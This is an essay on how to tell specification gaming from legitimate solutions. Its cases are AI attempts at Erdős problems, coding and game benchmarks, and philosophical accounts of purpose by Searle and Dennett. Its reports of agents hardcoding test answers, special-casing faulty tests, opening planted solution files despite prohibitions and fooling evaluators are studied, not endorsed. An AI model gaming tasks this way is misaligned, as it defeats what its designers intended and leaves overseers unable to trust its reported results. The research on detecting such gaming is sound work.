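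$$(f*g)(n) = \sum_{a+b=n} f(a)\,g(b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad (f*g)(n) = \sum_{ab=n} f(a)\,g(b)$$

The first uses pairs of numbers that add up to $n$, and the second uses pairs that multiply to $n$. Both are in common use.

Anyone familiar with the site's conventions would have known which convolution to use. The question was underdetermined for Aletheia only because Aletheia lacked that context, so these cases don't reveal any gap in what Erdős meant.

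The 12 ambiguous answers may be different. Feng and colleagues say some of the questions were open-ended. If Erdős asked for a good estimate of some quantity without having any particular precision in mind, we couldn't learn from any convention or archive how precise the estimate had to be. But the graders' uncertainty doesn't prove that he had none in mind in any given case.

Computer-checked proofs are only a partial remedy. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The paper cites the 6.5 percent figure in a footnote and claims that a complete Lean proof closes the gap. Such a proof would have exposed the 137 flawed answers but not the other 50, because Lean would accept a correct proof of a misread problem if somebody had translated the misreading into Lean. *LeanMarathon*'s system takes a separate file of target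 statements as input, so a person has already decided what the problem is.

### A condition missing from one paper

Problem 75 concerns graphs, which consist of points called vertices and lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give joined vertices different colours. An independent set is a group of vertices with no lines between them. Erdős asked whether a graph could have chromatic number $\aleph_1$, the smallest uncountable infinity, even though, for every $\epsilon > 0$, every large enough finite piece of it with $n$ vertices contains an independent set of more than $n^{1-\epsilon}$ vertices.

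Aletheia deduced that the answer is yes from a theorem Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The deduction was correct, and the problem it solved was not trivial. But when Feng and colleagues consulted outside experts, they discovered that Erdős had meant to ask about graphs with only $\aleph_1$ vertices. Bloom's site had accurately reproduced the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left this condition out.

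The condition makes a real difference, as another of the team's models showed when it tackled a stronger version of the problem, also without the condition. Its graph has a vertex for every pair $(x,y)$ with $x<y$ from some ordered set $D$, and a line joins $(x,y)$ to $(y,z)$. Any $n$ of these vertices include an independent set of at least $n/4$. To see why, toss a coin for each element of $D$ to decide whether it goes into a set $A$, and keep the pairs whose first element is in $A$ and whose second is not. Each pair has a one in four chance of surviving. No line can join two survivors, because the element they share would have to be both inside and outside $A$. However, the proof that this graph needs $\aleph_1$ colours uses a set $D$ with more than $\aleph_1$ elements, so the graph has too many vertices for the problem Erdős intended. (The proof also assumes the continuum hypothesis, which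 the human mathematicians added to repair an invalid step.)

The evidence for the intended version comes from expert opinion and parallel papers. A 1982 paper by Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi includes the condition, as does another paper that Erdős published in 1995. He is therefore unlikely to have changed his mind, and a slip is the best explanation for the omission. These parallel texts exist because he posed the same problems repeatedly. In the introduction to *Some of My Favourite Problems in Number Theory, Combinatorics, and Geometry*, the paper with the flawed wording, Erdős admits that he "cannot avoid repetition".

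However, a condition that appears in one paper and not in another isn't always a slip. In Problem 654, Erdős asked whether, among $n$ points in the plane with no four on a circle, one must have nearly $n$ different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample by putting all the points on two perpendicular lines, so that every point has fewer than $\tfrac{3}{4}n$ different distances. Earlier papers had posed a weaker question and had also required that no three points lie on a line, which rules out this arrangement. Feng and colleagues therefore credited Aletheia with solving only part of the problem, although it had fully answered the question as worded on the site. Yet Erdős called the version without the condition "perhaps too optimistic", which sounds like he was making a deliberately bold conjecture. If he left the condition out on purpose, Aletheia answered the question he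 meant to ask in that paper.

### An easy version and a hard one

Erdős posed Problem 124 in three papers, and in two of them he left out a key hypothesis. Take some whole numbers $d_1 < d_2 < \dots < d_r$, all at least 3, with

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1} + \frac{1}{d_2-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r-1} \ge 1$$

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac16=1$. The problem is whether we can make every sufficiently large whole number by adding powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, which proved within hours that we can.

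The proof is short if the powers include $d^0 = 1$. List the powers of all the bases in increasing order and pick any entry $x$. The powers of a base $d$ that are below $x$ add up to at least $(x-1)/(d-1)$. By the condition on the bases, these sums total at least $x-1$. So no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, and Brown's criterion then implies that every whole number is a sum of entries. The argument fails if we leave out the zeroth powers. With 3, 4 and 7, the list then starts at 3, and we can't make 1 or 2.

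The harder version, which uses only powers with exponent at least some $k \ge 1$, goes back to *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdős and colleagues, 1996). The easy version appeared in two problem collections in 1997, after Erdős's death. Counting papers would favour the easy version here, but in Problem 75 it would favour the version with the extra condition.

In Nguyễn's online thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom thought it possible that Erdős knew the easy argument, had the harder version in mind and miswrote it, but he called this "pure speculation". He also noted some evidence against this, since the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument. Its authors may have overlooked it, in which case Erdős could have asked the easy question in earnest.

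Mathematicians have not had to choose between the two versions. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in a library of conjectures written in Lean, states them separately and credits Erdős with the one that Aristotle solved. The page records what Erdős wrote and leaves open which version he meant.

The case for a slip rests largely on how easy the stated version is, and Problem 333 shows why such evidence is weak. The question is whether we can obtain every sparse set of whole numbers by adding pairs from a certain kind of very sparse set. Erdős and Ronald Graham posed it in 1980, but the negative answer follows from a theorem Erdős had published with Donald Newman in 1977. Feng and colleagues find this puzzling, but they count the problem among the 13 that Aletheia correctly addressed, and nobody concluded that Erdős must have meant something harder.

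A problem may stay open for decades without being hard. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that nobody had seriously studied many of the easier problems.

### Restating a problem in its intended spirit

Problem 728 shows triviality working better as evidence. It concerns factorials, where $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes it as asking how large $a+b-n$ can be if

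$$a!\,b! \quad \text{divides} \quad n!\,(a+b-n)!$$

Without further restrictions, we can take $a = n$. Both expressions are then $n!\,b!$, and $a+b-n$ equals $b$, which can be as large as we like. Anyone who works with factorials would notice this almost at once, so it is very hard to believe Erdős was asking about it. Forbidding $a = n$ isn't enough, because $a = n-1$ also works whenever $b$ divides $n$, as with $n = 10$, $a = 9$ and $b = 5$. Sothanaphan mentions that one way to exclude the easy solutions is to require that $a$ and $b$ be at most $(1-\epsilon)n$ for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$.

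Another clue comes from a related problem, in which $a!\,b!$ has to divide $n!$ alone. Erdős had proved that $a+b-n$ is then at most roughly a constant times $\log n$. A natural question is whether the extra factor in Problem 728 allows $a+b-n$ to be larger, and $\log n$ is the natural scale for the comparison.

On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The website's wording of the problem was still vague, and the proof resolved only one version of it. People on the site's forum discussed what Erdős had intended and agreed that this was a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to the version they had settled on, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a proof of that version. This second proof shows that $a+b-n$ can lie between $C_1 \log n$ and $C_2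 \log n$ infinitely often, for any positive constants $C_1 < C_2$.

The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved the problem in its spirit, "as reconstructed by" the website's community. The forum reached its verdict after seeing a candidate solution, and Shankar and colleagues observed that people who judge outputs often revise their criteria as they go. But the objection to $a = n$ doesn't depend on having seen anyone's proof, so the forum was explaining a restriction that the question had always needed.

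This evidence doesn't establish that Erdős had $(1-\epsilon)n$ in mind as the restriction, or that he had an exact one in mind at all. Whether the proof solves the problem doesn't depend on the exact restriction, because the proof uses values of $a$ and $b$ extremely close to $n/2$, which satisfy any restriction that anyone would plausibly impose to remove the easy solutions. If we treat each plausible restriction as an admissible way of making the problem precise, the proof succeeds on all of them.

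It is less clear that the problem is "fully resolved", as the forum decided. A complete answer to how large $a+b-n$ can be would include an upper limit, and Tao observed that the same method gives gaps much larger than any multiple of $\log n$. The verdict makes sense if Erdős wanted to know only whether the gap could reach every multiple of $\log n$.

### Finding out what Erdős meant and choosing a good problem

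Parallel papers and conventions are evidence of what Erdős meant. The triviality of a reading is evidence that he didn't mean it only if he would have noticed the easy solution. He would surely have noticed $a = n$ in Problem 728. We can be much less confident that he would have noticed that Brown's criterion applies to Problem 124, and in Problem 333 he seems to have missed a consequence of his own theorem.

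How interesting a problem is provides an even weaker guide to what Erdős meant, because he asked many minor questions. The prizes he offered are more informative. In the website's FAQ, Bloom calls them a reasonable measure, in many cases, of how interesting or difficult Erdős thought a problem was. A one-line solution to a problem as stated would be a strong sign that he had misstated it if the problem carried a large prize.

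In his own work, Bloom sometimes recovers a problem's meaning and sometimes chooses it. He tells readers that he sometimes rewrites a problem into the form he finds most elegant or readable, and asks them to let him know if he has accidentally changed its content. That request makes sense only if there is some content to preserve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a different procedure for their benchmark of 68 problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom calls his selection of problems personal and subjective. When a problem was not well-posed and contained several candidate questions, they took the one that seemed to best capture its "spirit", which was usually the hardest. Choosing the hardest question is a good way to build a difficult test, but it is not evidence that Erdős had that question in mind.

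The choice can determine whether a problem counts as solved. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss an agent's work on Problem 741, which uses the word "density" for the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. As we count higher, this share may settle at a single value, the exact density, or it may keep rising and falling. If it keeps rising and falling, the upper density is the highest level it keeps returning to and the lower density is the lowest. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, but the lower-density version remains open. The website now marks the problem as solved. Unless something about Erdős's purpose favours one of these meanings, there is no single correct answer to whether the agent solved the problem he set.

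Discovering which problem Erdős meant is different from choosing which one to work on. If a letter turned up in which he said he had meant the easy version of Problem 124, historians of mathematics would have to accept that he had asked an easy question. Mathematicians would probably go on working on the harder version because it is the better problem. They would still agree about which version deserves attention, so that agreement can't be the same thing as knowing what he meant.

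Other designers seldom leave so much evidence, although most designers of AI tasks, unlike Erdős, are alive and can answer questions. A team that writes a reward function usually writes only one version, and nobody publishes a page of conventions for "helpful" or "a fair summary". Mathematicians also agree unusually well about what follows from a statement and whether a solution is trivial. Even so, Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part of their work was checking whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problems.

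### When solving a flawed statement is gaming

The 50 misdirected proofs satisfied a specification, at least on one reading, but whether they fell short depends on whose intention we consider. Feng's team set the task for Aletheia and wanted solutions to the problems Erdős had intended, so for them these answers fell short. Someone who maintains a list of problems might be glad to have them, because an unexpectedly easy proof shows that a statement needs repair. In the thread that Nguyễn started, Joseph Myers proposed testing AI systems on the whole Lean library of conjectures and reporting the misformalized statements they exposed alongside their successes and failures.

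It also matters what a system does when it notices more than one version. With Problem 654, Aletheia pointed out the additional condition that no three points lie on a line, and tried to answer that version too. Its answer was wrong, but a reader could see that there were two questions. A system would come much closer to cheating if it recognised the intended problem, found it too hard and presented a proof of the easy version as a full solution.

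Grades for the finished proofs can't distinguish deliberately exploiting a loophole from an honest misreading. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a database of AI attempts at open problems, uses the label "technicality" for answers that formally address the statement but not the intended problem. An answer could receive this label because the system exploited a loophole, or because it used the wrong kind of convolution when nobody had stated which convention applied.

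## How benchmarks fix the intended task and how far judges agree

Researchers who measure how often AI systems game their tasks have to classify hundreds or thousands of runs, so they can't investigate each one as thoroughly as mathematicians investigated the Erdős problems. They can decide beforehand what will count as a violation and build tasks in which a program can detect it, or they can ask people or language models to label each run. Many benchmarks use both methods.

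### Tests that contradict the task

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems from an existing collection. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem statement, a file for its solution, most of the test cases and the script that ran them. It could edit any of these files, so cheating was easy. For example, it could "hardcode" the expected answers by typing them into the program instead of writing code to compute them. The researchers count hardcoding and tampering with the tests as reward hacking. They looked for it with hidden tests, a check for edited test files and a language model that judged the final code, and a person reviewed the runs these methods flagged.

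Gabor and colleagues classify nine of the problems as ambiguous, because the tests either reject some answers that the problem statement allows or contradict the statement outright. On the other 145 problems, OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers once, Anthropic's Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI never. On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex did so four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. The sample is small, and the researchers noticed two of the nine only while reviewing runs, which could have inflated the rate. But a rise from at most 2 percent to between 22 and 44 percent is unlikely to be due to chance.

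In one of the ambiguous problems, a program receives a number $N$ and must find two positive integers $A$ and $M$ such that $N$ is the smallest positive exponent for which $A^N - 1$ is a multiple of $M$. For $N = 1$, every pair with $M = 1$ works, but the test accepts only $A = 20250126$. A program that computed valid pairs in general but hard-coded this one would be correct by the problem statement and would also pass the test, so it is hard to see how it would fall short of anything the designer wanted. Gabor and colleagues take a similar view of a real submission that calculated its answers properly and then printed some of them with the exact number of decimal places the tests required. They overruled GPT-5, which was acting as the judge and had flagged the program.

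Another problem asks for positive integers, but one of its tests requires the answer "3 0" for the input 27. Because 0 is not positive, no program can both follow the problem statement and pass that test. GPT-5, working as the agent, added special code to produce the faulty answer.

Someone who sets this task without noticing the conflict wants a program that solves the stated problem and passes the tests, but the agent can do only one. If the tests were just a check on the stated problem, the special code went against the designer's intention. But if other software depended on the outputs in the tests, following the statement would have gone against it instead. In a programming contest the statement normally takes priority, while in a company the tests may be the better record of what people need. A designer who never considered a conflict may not have decided which should take priority.

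Gabor and colleagues count the special code as reward hacking because GPT-5 used it to pass the tests instead of writing a correct program. They also call the case debatable and say they had not anticipated it, so they had to extend their criteria after seeing the result, which resembles criteria drift in people.

An agent could also correct the faulty test. Gabor and colleagues accept that one could reasonably call this harmless or even desirable. They contrast their work with ImpossibleBench, which deliberately altered tests so that no correct program could pass and counted every agent that passed as a hacker. Those agents had explicit instructions not to modify the tests, so any that did clearly disobeyed. But many of them had repaired a test that was wrong, and a user who had written it by mistake might have thanked them.

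### Planted files and unstated permissions

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, remove the need for a judge by planting the opportunities to cheat themselves. They took text versions of games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi and added a simulated file system for the agent to explore. Depending on the game, it contains the solution, source code with a useful bug, or an opponent's private instructions. For each planted hack $h$, the environment computes

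$$h(o, a) \in \{0, 1\}$$

which is 1 exactly when action $a$, taken after observation $o$, triggers the hack. Opening the solution file always triggers it. Across 21 games and 12 models, an average of 17.2 percent of trials, each a series of three games, included at least one hack.

The program detects these events reliably, but detecting them doesn't settle whether they go against what anyone asked for. The prompts include an instruction to follow the rules of the game, but none about how the agent may use the files. Roth and colleagues left this out deliberately, because real instructions never list every permitted and forbidden action. They write that ambiguous tasks and open-ended surroundings create "a grey area where reward hacking emerges".

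Some cases are clearer than the prompt makes them look. Wordle is a guessing game, so looking up the word defeats the purpose whether or not anyone mentions files. Minesweeper is less clear. Uncovering the same cell twice triggers a planted bug that reveals where the mines are, and a player might do that by mistake. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident and that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. They argue that most hacks are deliberate, because models often acknowledge the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, and because a model that has hacked once in a series of games nearly always does it again. This is good evidence that the hacks were deliberate, but weaker evidence about what the task allowed.

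Roth and colleagues also varied the prompt. One version gave only the rules of the game, another told the agent to obey them, and another prohibited hacking. Hack rates fell for all five models as the instructions became stricter, though not to zero. An agent that hacks despite the prohibition acts against a stated intention. The hacks that the prohibition prevented are harder to interpret. Without the prohibition, the models may have known that reading the file was unwelcome and done it anyway, or they may have assumed it was allowed.

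### Two judges and Cohen's kappa

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on building models that predict a value from a table of numbers. Each table had a planted shortcut, a feature that an agent could exploit to score well on a public test but that was useless on a hidden one. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged whether each run was reward hacking. They agreed on 1,177 of 1,258 runs, or 93.6 percent.

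Two judges who handed out labels at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate we would expect if each judge used each label as often as it really did but paid no attention to the runs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Claude labelled 54.8 percent of the runs as hacking and GPT-5.4 labelled 59.4 percent. By chance, both would choose "hacking" for $0.548 \times 0.594$, or about 32.5 percent of runs, and both would choose "not hacking" for $0.452 \times 0.406$, or about 18.4 percent. So $p_e$ is about 0.509, and

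$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.936 - 0.509}{1 - 0.509} \approx 0.87$$

Prasad and colleagues report 0.872, which is high.

The correction for chance agreement matters more on one of their three tasks, where the values to predict are coin flips and no honest method can expect to beat 50 percent. The judges agreed on 86.4 percent of these runs, but kappa was only 0.52, because both judges rarely chose "hacking" and would have agreed on about 72 percent of the runs by chance. Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the judges' different thresholds for noise. For example, an agent that scores 54 percent may have been lucky or may have fitted its model to the public answers. The judges' instructions don't specify how large an excess is suspicious, and the researchers may never have settled on a figure.

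Prasad and colleagues also collected 31 human labels, mostly for difficult runs. With unclear cases excluded, each model matched the human label 19 times out of 25. When the two models agreed, the human label matched their verdict in 18 of 23 cases and contradicted it in the other five. They point out that the sample was not random, and the models probably do better on ordinary runs.

The judges' instructions define reward hacking, name the shortcut planted in each task, and include each run's score on the hidden test. A high kappa therefore shows that two models apply the researchers' definition in nearly the same way, but it is much weaker evidence that the definition matches what the agents were asked to do.

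The difference matters for the task with the most reported hacking, 82.5 percent. Each row of its table belongs to an "entity", such as a particular user or device, and the same entities appear in the training data and the public test. An agent can score well by averaging an entity's past values from the training data, which the basic instructions don't prohibit. The method fails on the hidden test because the entities there are new. Half of the runs included a warning against such shortcuts, and the rest included only the instruction to get the lowest possible error. A model that remembers past customers would suit a company that wanted forecasts about them, but not one that wanted forecasts about new customers. Prasad's team had planted the shortcut, so its own intention was clear, and the judges knew about the shortcut, but an agent without the warning had to guess what the team intended.

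### Judges who draw the line in different places

Agreement was far lower in *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents repair faults in running software. Four language models classified attempts as honest, suspicious or exploits. Of the 2,272 attempts that no model refused to judge, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15.0 percent as suspicious or as exploits, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68.3 percent. Kappa for pairs of judges ranged from 0.12 to 0.67.

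Yet the judges agreed much more closely about which attempts were worse. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had a kappa of only 0.20, but the correlation between their rankings of the attempts was 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. They differed mainly over how bad an attempt had to look before they flagged it. This kind of disagreement doesn't show that the designers' intention was indeterminate, because "suspicious" describes the strength of the evidence, and two judges can require different amounts of evidence for a charge that is simply true or false. Fu and colleagues add that the figures don't show which judge is more accurate.

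He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, studied disagreement about what a written rule requires. They took 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models, and asked five other language models whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with each rule, yes or no. They measured disagreement by Shannon entropy. If $P(y)$ is the share of judges who give answer $y$, then

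$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y) \log_2 P(y)$$

This is 0 when the judges are unanimous, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two rules this happened in more than 85 percent. One of these two requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, and the other requires it to indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit. The wording of the equality rule leaves unclear whether it covers every response or only those where equality is relevant, so a chatbot that helps someone fix a spreadsheet formula without mentioning equality may or may not have broken it. Some of the disagreement may also be error, since the five judges were fairly small models.

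Consistency in one judge doesn't show that a rule is clear. He and colleagues had one of the five models apply the equality rule under twelve interpretive strategies adapted from those lawyers use, and its answers hardly changed. But the same rule produced some of the worst disagreement between models.

He and colleagues also found that judges agree more when they receive guidance. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no strategy to follow. Rewriting rules also had a large effect. In a test with one model and the twelve strategies, they replaced a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty with a duty not to "promote or condone" it, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. But the new rule requires less, since a cake recipe complies with it and arguably doesn't comply with the old one. Most of the seven people who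 compared the two versions, however, did not see a substantial change in meaning. In a more extreme case, an automatic rewriter turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme that promotes safety and good behaviour. Judges can easily check for a song, but that isn't what the original rule's writers wanted. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended.

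### What agreement can show

Agreement among judges is good evidence that a designer's intention covers a case only if the judges would probably have disagreed when it didn't. If a dozen people read the Wordle prompt without being given a definition of hacking, and each independently decides that opening the solution file defeats the purpose of the game, they evidently share a reading of the task, and a designer who knows the game very likely shares it too. But if their instructions had already defined opening the file as a hack, they would have agreed whatever the designer intended.

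Judges who were trained alike may also agree because they have the same habits. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they choose the better of two responses. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$, the judges provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

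independent ones. Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right more than 90 percent of the time on one of the tests, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture.

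Hossain and colleagues could count errors because they had trusted answers to compare with. When a designer's intention doesn't cover a case, there is no right answer, but shared habits could still lead every judge to the same verdict. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that automated judges agreed with one another more than with human labels. Its suggested causes include literal reading, shared training and unstated conventions, though its data can't separate them.

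A yes-or-no question can also hide judges' doubt. If every judge thinks a run could reasonably count as either gaming or legitimate, and they all answer yes when in doubt, they will agree perfectly even though none of them thinks the matter is settled. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. In their study of toxic comments, the usual method of choosing a judge model picked one that performed 34 percent worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. The mathematicians who graded Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems had some of this freedom, since they could call an answer ambiguous.

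Benchmark builders also tend to remove the cases on which people would disagree. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers reviewed artificially generated records of coding agents at work and agreed with a kappa of 0.82. They accepted about 81 percent of the records, and the researchers kept only those 517. Rejections were more common in the more subjective categories of hacking. This filtering is a sensible way to build a test for automatic detectors, but it leaves too few hard cases to show how the detectors would handle a real dispute.

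EvilGenie kept its ambiguous problems and reported them separately, so we can compare the same judge on clear and ambiguous problems. GPT-5 disagreed with the human verdict on 1 of 290 Codex and Claude Code solutions to the clear problems, and on 4 of 18 to the ambiguous ones. Gabor and colleagues marked those four as errors, but wrote that there was a reasonable argument for GPT-5's answer in nearly all of them.

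## Whether gaming claims are objective or relative to an observer

Two people can watch the same run, agree on everything that happened, and still classify it differently because they want different things from the system. Krakovna and colleagues describe two such observers. One develops learning algorithms and may use Atari games to test whether an algorithm can solve hard tasks. This person would see an agent that exploits a loophole as "a good sign", because it has found a new way to reach the objective. The other wants Lego bricks stacked and would see the same ingenuity as a problem.

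Krakovna and colleagues say that they have no objective way to tell the flipped brick from Move 37. This could mean that there is no fact about which solutions are gaming, or only that nobody has a test for it. The rest of their account suggests the second reading. Their diagram arranges surprising solutions by how correct the specification was, and they want specifications to reflect the designer's intent accurately. So we can't place a solution on the spectrum from the behaviour alone, but we might be able to if we knew the intent. The spectrum doesn't make the matter subjective either, because a property can come in degrees, as baldness does, and still have clear cases that don't depend on the observer.

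It is less clear what changes between the two points of view. Krakovna and colleagues still use the phrase "specification gaming" for behavior the algorithm developer welcomes, as if the agent had gamed its task from either point of view and the developer didn't mind. But they define gaming as a failure to achieve the intended outcome. If the developer intended only that the agent score as highly as it could, then the boat that circled in CoastRunners achieved the intended outcome and was not gaming by their definition.

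### Debts and matters of taste

People who say that gaming is relative could mean any of these:

- Whether a behaviour is gaming depends on what a designer intended.
- It depends on whose intention we consult, when several people have a stake in the task.
- It depends on who is passing judgement.

A claim that a system is gaming its specification can depend on the designer's intention and still be completely objective. In the same way, if Maria owes Tom £50 and owes Priya nothing, she is a debtor relative to Tom but not to Priya. It is still a fact that she owes Tom the money, and anyone who denies it is wrong, including Maria.

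Write $G(b, s, i)$ for "behaviour $b$ games specification $s$, measured against intention $i$". Let $b$ be the boat's circling and $s$ the game's score. Then

$$G(b, s, i_{\text{race}}) \text{ is true} \quad \text{and} \quad G(b, s, i_{\text{score}}) \text{ is false}$$

where $i_{\text{race}}$ is the intention that the boat finish the race and $i_{\text{score}}$ is the intention that it collect points. These statements don't conflict, and the same person can accept both. "The boat gamed its specification" is incomplete until we know which intention the speaker has in mind, just as "Maria owes £50" is incomplete until we know to whom. Usually the context makes this clear. Choosing whose intention to consult means choosing a value for $i$, and once we have chosen it, our own opinion of the boat makes no difference.

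If gaming also depended on the judge, the formula would need a fourth place for the judge, $G(b, s, i, j)$. Two judges could then reach opposite verdicts about the same behaviour, specification and intention, and both be right. Some statements seem to depend on the judge in this way. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, contrasts "Rembrandt was born in 1606", which is true or false whatever anyone feels, with "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens", which he calls a matter of opinion.

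People don't treat accusations of gaming as relative to the judge, as they might treat opinions about painters. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned a grasping task from human feedback. It hovered between the camera and the object so that it looked to the evaluator as if it were gripping the object. An evaluator who then saw the scene from the side would say that the hand had fooled her. If gaming were relative to the judge, the hand would have done nothing wrong from her original standpoint, and she would say instead that it used to be grasping the object, as far as she was concerned, and had now stopped.

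Similarly, if the standard were whatever the judges currently want, a system could clear itself of gaming by changing what they want. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system for directing traffic that nudges users towards destinations that are easier to reach. Großmann calls this kind of effect "performative target shift", because the system changes the preferences by which people will later evaluate it. We should therefore compare a system's behaviour with the intention people had when they set the task.

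Gaming claims are more plausibly relative to the judge when the designer's intention leaves open whether the behaviour is acceptable. One judge may count the hobbyist's figure that walked on its hands as a success and another may not, without either being mistaken about what the hobbyist intended. But then each judge is applying their own standard to a case her intention didn't settle, and they aren't disagreeing about whether the figure went against that intention.

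### A twenty-dollar bill

Gaming claims depend on purposes, which would still be a problem if purposes existed only relative to an observer. Searle and Daniel Dennett disagree about whether they do. Both accept that a machine's purpose comes from outside the machine, but they have different views of the people who supply it.

Searle (1995) asks how there can be an objective world of money, governments and football games. He distinguishes observer-independent features of the world, such as mass and gravity, from observer-relative ones, which depend on people's attitudes. His rough test is whether a feature could have existed if there had never been conscious beings. The Moon would still attract the Earth, but no piece of paper would be a twenty-dollar bill. A bill is money partly because people intend it to be and treat it as money, not because of its chemistry.

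For Searle, all functions are observer-relative in this sense. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* explains why tools puzzle him. A screwdriver has a function, but the basic objects of physics have none, so the function must come from the people who make and use screwdrivers. Searle applies this even to the heart. We say its function is to pump blood because we value survival. If we thought the most important thing in the universe was to glorify God with a thumping noise, we would say its function was to thump.

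The word "observer" is misleading here, because the relevant people are the ones who use the money. A bystander who decides that a genuine twenty-dollar bill is worthless is mistaken. Searle calls such facts epistemically objective, meaning that we can find out whether they hold without consulting our own preferences, even though they would not exist without human attitudes.

Gaming fits this description well. In a world without conscious beings, a metal arm might by chance flip a brick while a number rose in some circuit, but the arm would not have gamed anything. The number is a score and stacking is the goal only because people made them so. Once they have done so, it is a fact that the flip earned the score and missed the goal.

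Searle adds that the attitudes themselves are not observer-relative. The bill is money only because people think it is, but a person can think so whether or not anybody else thinks she does. On this view, Popov's team wanted a stack whether or not anyone interpreted them as wanting one.

### The coin detector that moved to Panama

In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, Dennett (1990) denies that anyone has a privileged position from which to say what a thing is for. The inventor is "just another user", who usually knows more about the device than others but can still be wrong. Someone who sets out to build a new kind of alarm clock may end up with a paperweight. The computer is an excellent word processor, even though Alan Turing and John von Neumann might have disowned that use of their machine.

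Users can't cancel an accusation of gaming by finding a new use for the result, because the accusation is about the system's original purpose. Somebody might turn the circling boat into a screensaver, and circling would then be exactly what they wanted, but OpenAI's researchers had trained it to race. Dennett accepts that an artifact's original purpose can be an "incontrovertible historical fact".

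Dennett's best-known example is a device in a soft-drink machine that recognises US quarters, which he calls a "two-bitser" after an old nickname for the coin. Inserting a quarter puts the device into an internal state that Dennett labels Q. Some slugs (worthless metal discs) also put it into state Q, and we count those cases as errors. Now suppose somebody installs the device in Panama, where people pay with quarter-balboas. These have the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as US quarters, so they also put the device into state Q. Accepting a quarter-balboa was an error in the United States, but in Panama it is what the owner wants, and accepting a US quarter is now the error, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

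A slug that a vending machine accepts resembles an exploit in a reward function, because it passes the test but isn't what the owner wanted. Which objects count as slugs depends on what people are using the machine for, not on who is watching. If the machine is being used in Panama to take quarter-balboas, an American tourist who calls this a malfunction is mistaken. Shipping the machine back to the United States next year would not turn this year's sales into errors either.

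Searle could agree with all of this. But Dennett thinks the same rules of interpretation apply to human minds. He imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. When visitors bring acetylene, the tribe calls that glug too. This is a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gas of that general kind. Nothing in the tribe's past behaviour or present dispositions favours either meaning, and Dennett holds that no deeper fact does. They will have to choose a meaning once they learn some chemistry, but their choice won't show what they meant before.

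A brain scan can sometimes help show what a person meant. Dennett describes a man who scribbles "GRAND LEGS—SEIZE OURS!" just before falling into a coma. A scan shows that he was writing in French, where the words mean "large legacy, sixteen bears", and a rich uncle has indeed left him sixteen dancing bears. But whatever a scan finds also needs interpreting, and it may not settle the matter. Dennett was once persuaded to umpire a baseball game, and on a close play he gave the hand signal for "out" while shouting "safe". When people asked which he had meant, he honestly couldn't say, and a scan might have found both intentions in his brain. He decided to go by the shout because he was more practised at speaking than at signalling, and he points out that anyone else could have reasoned the same way.

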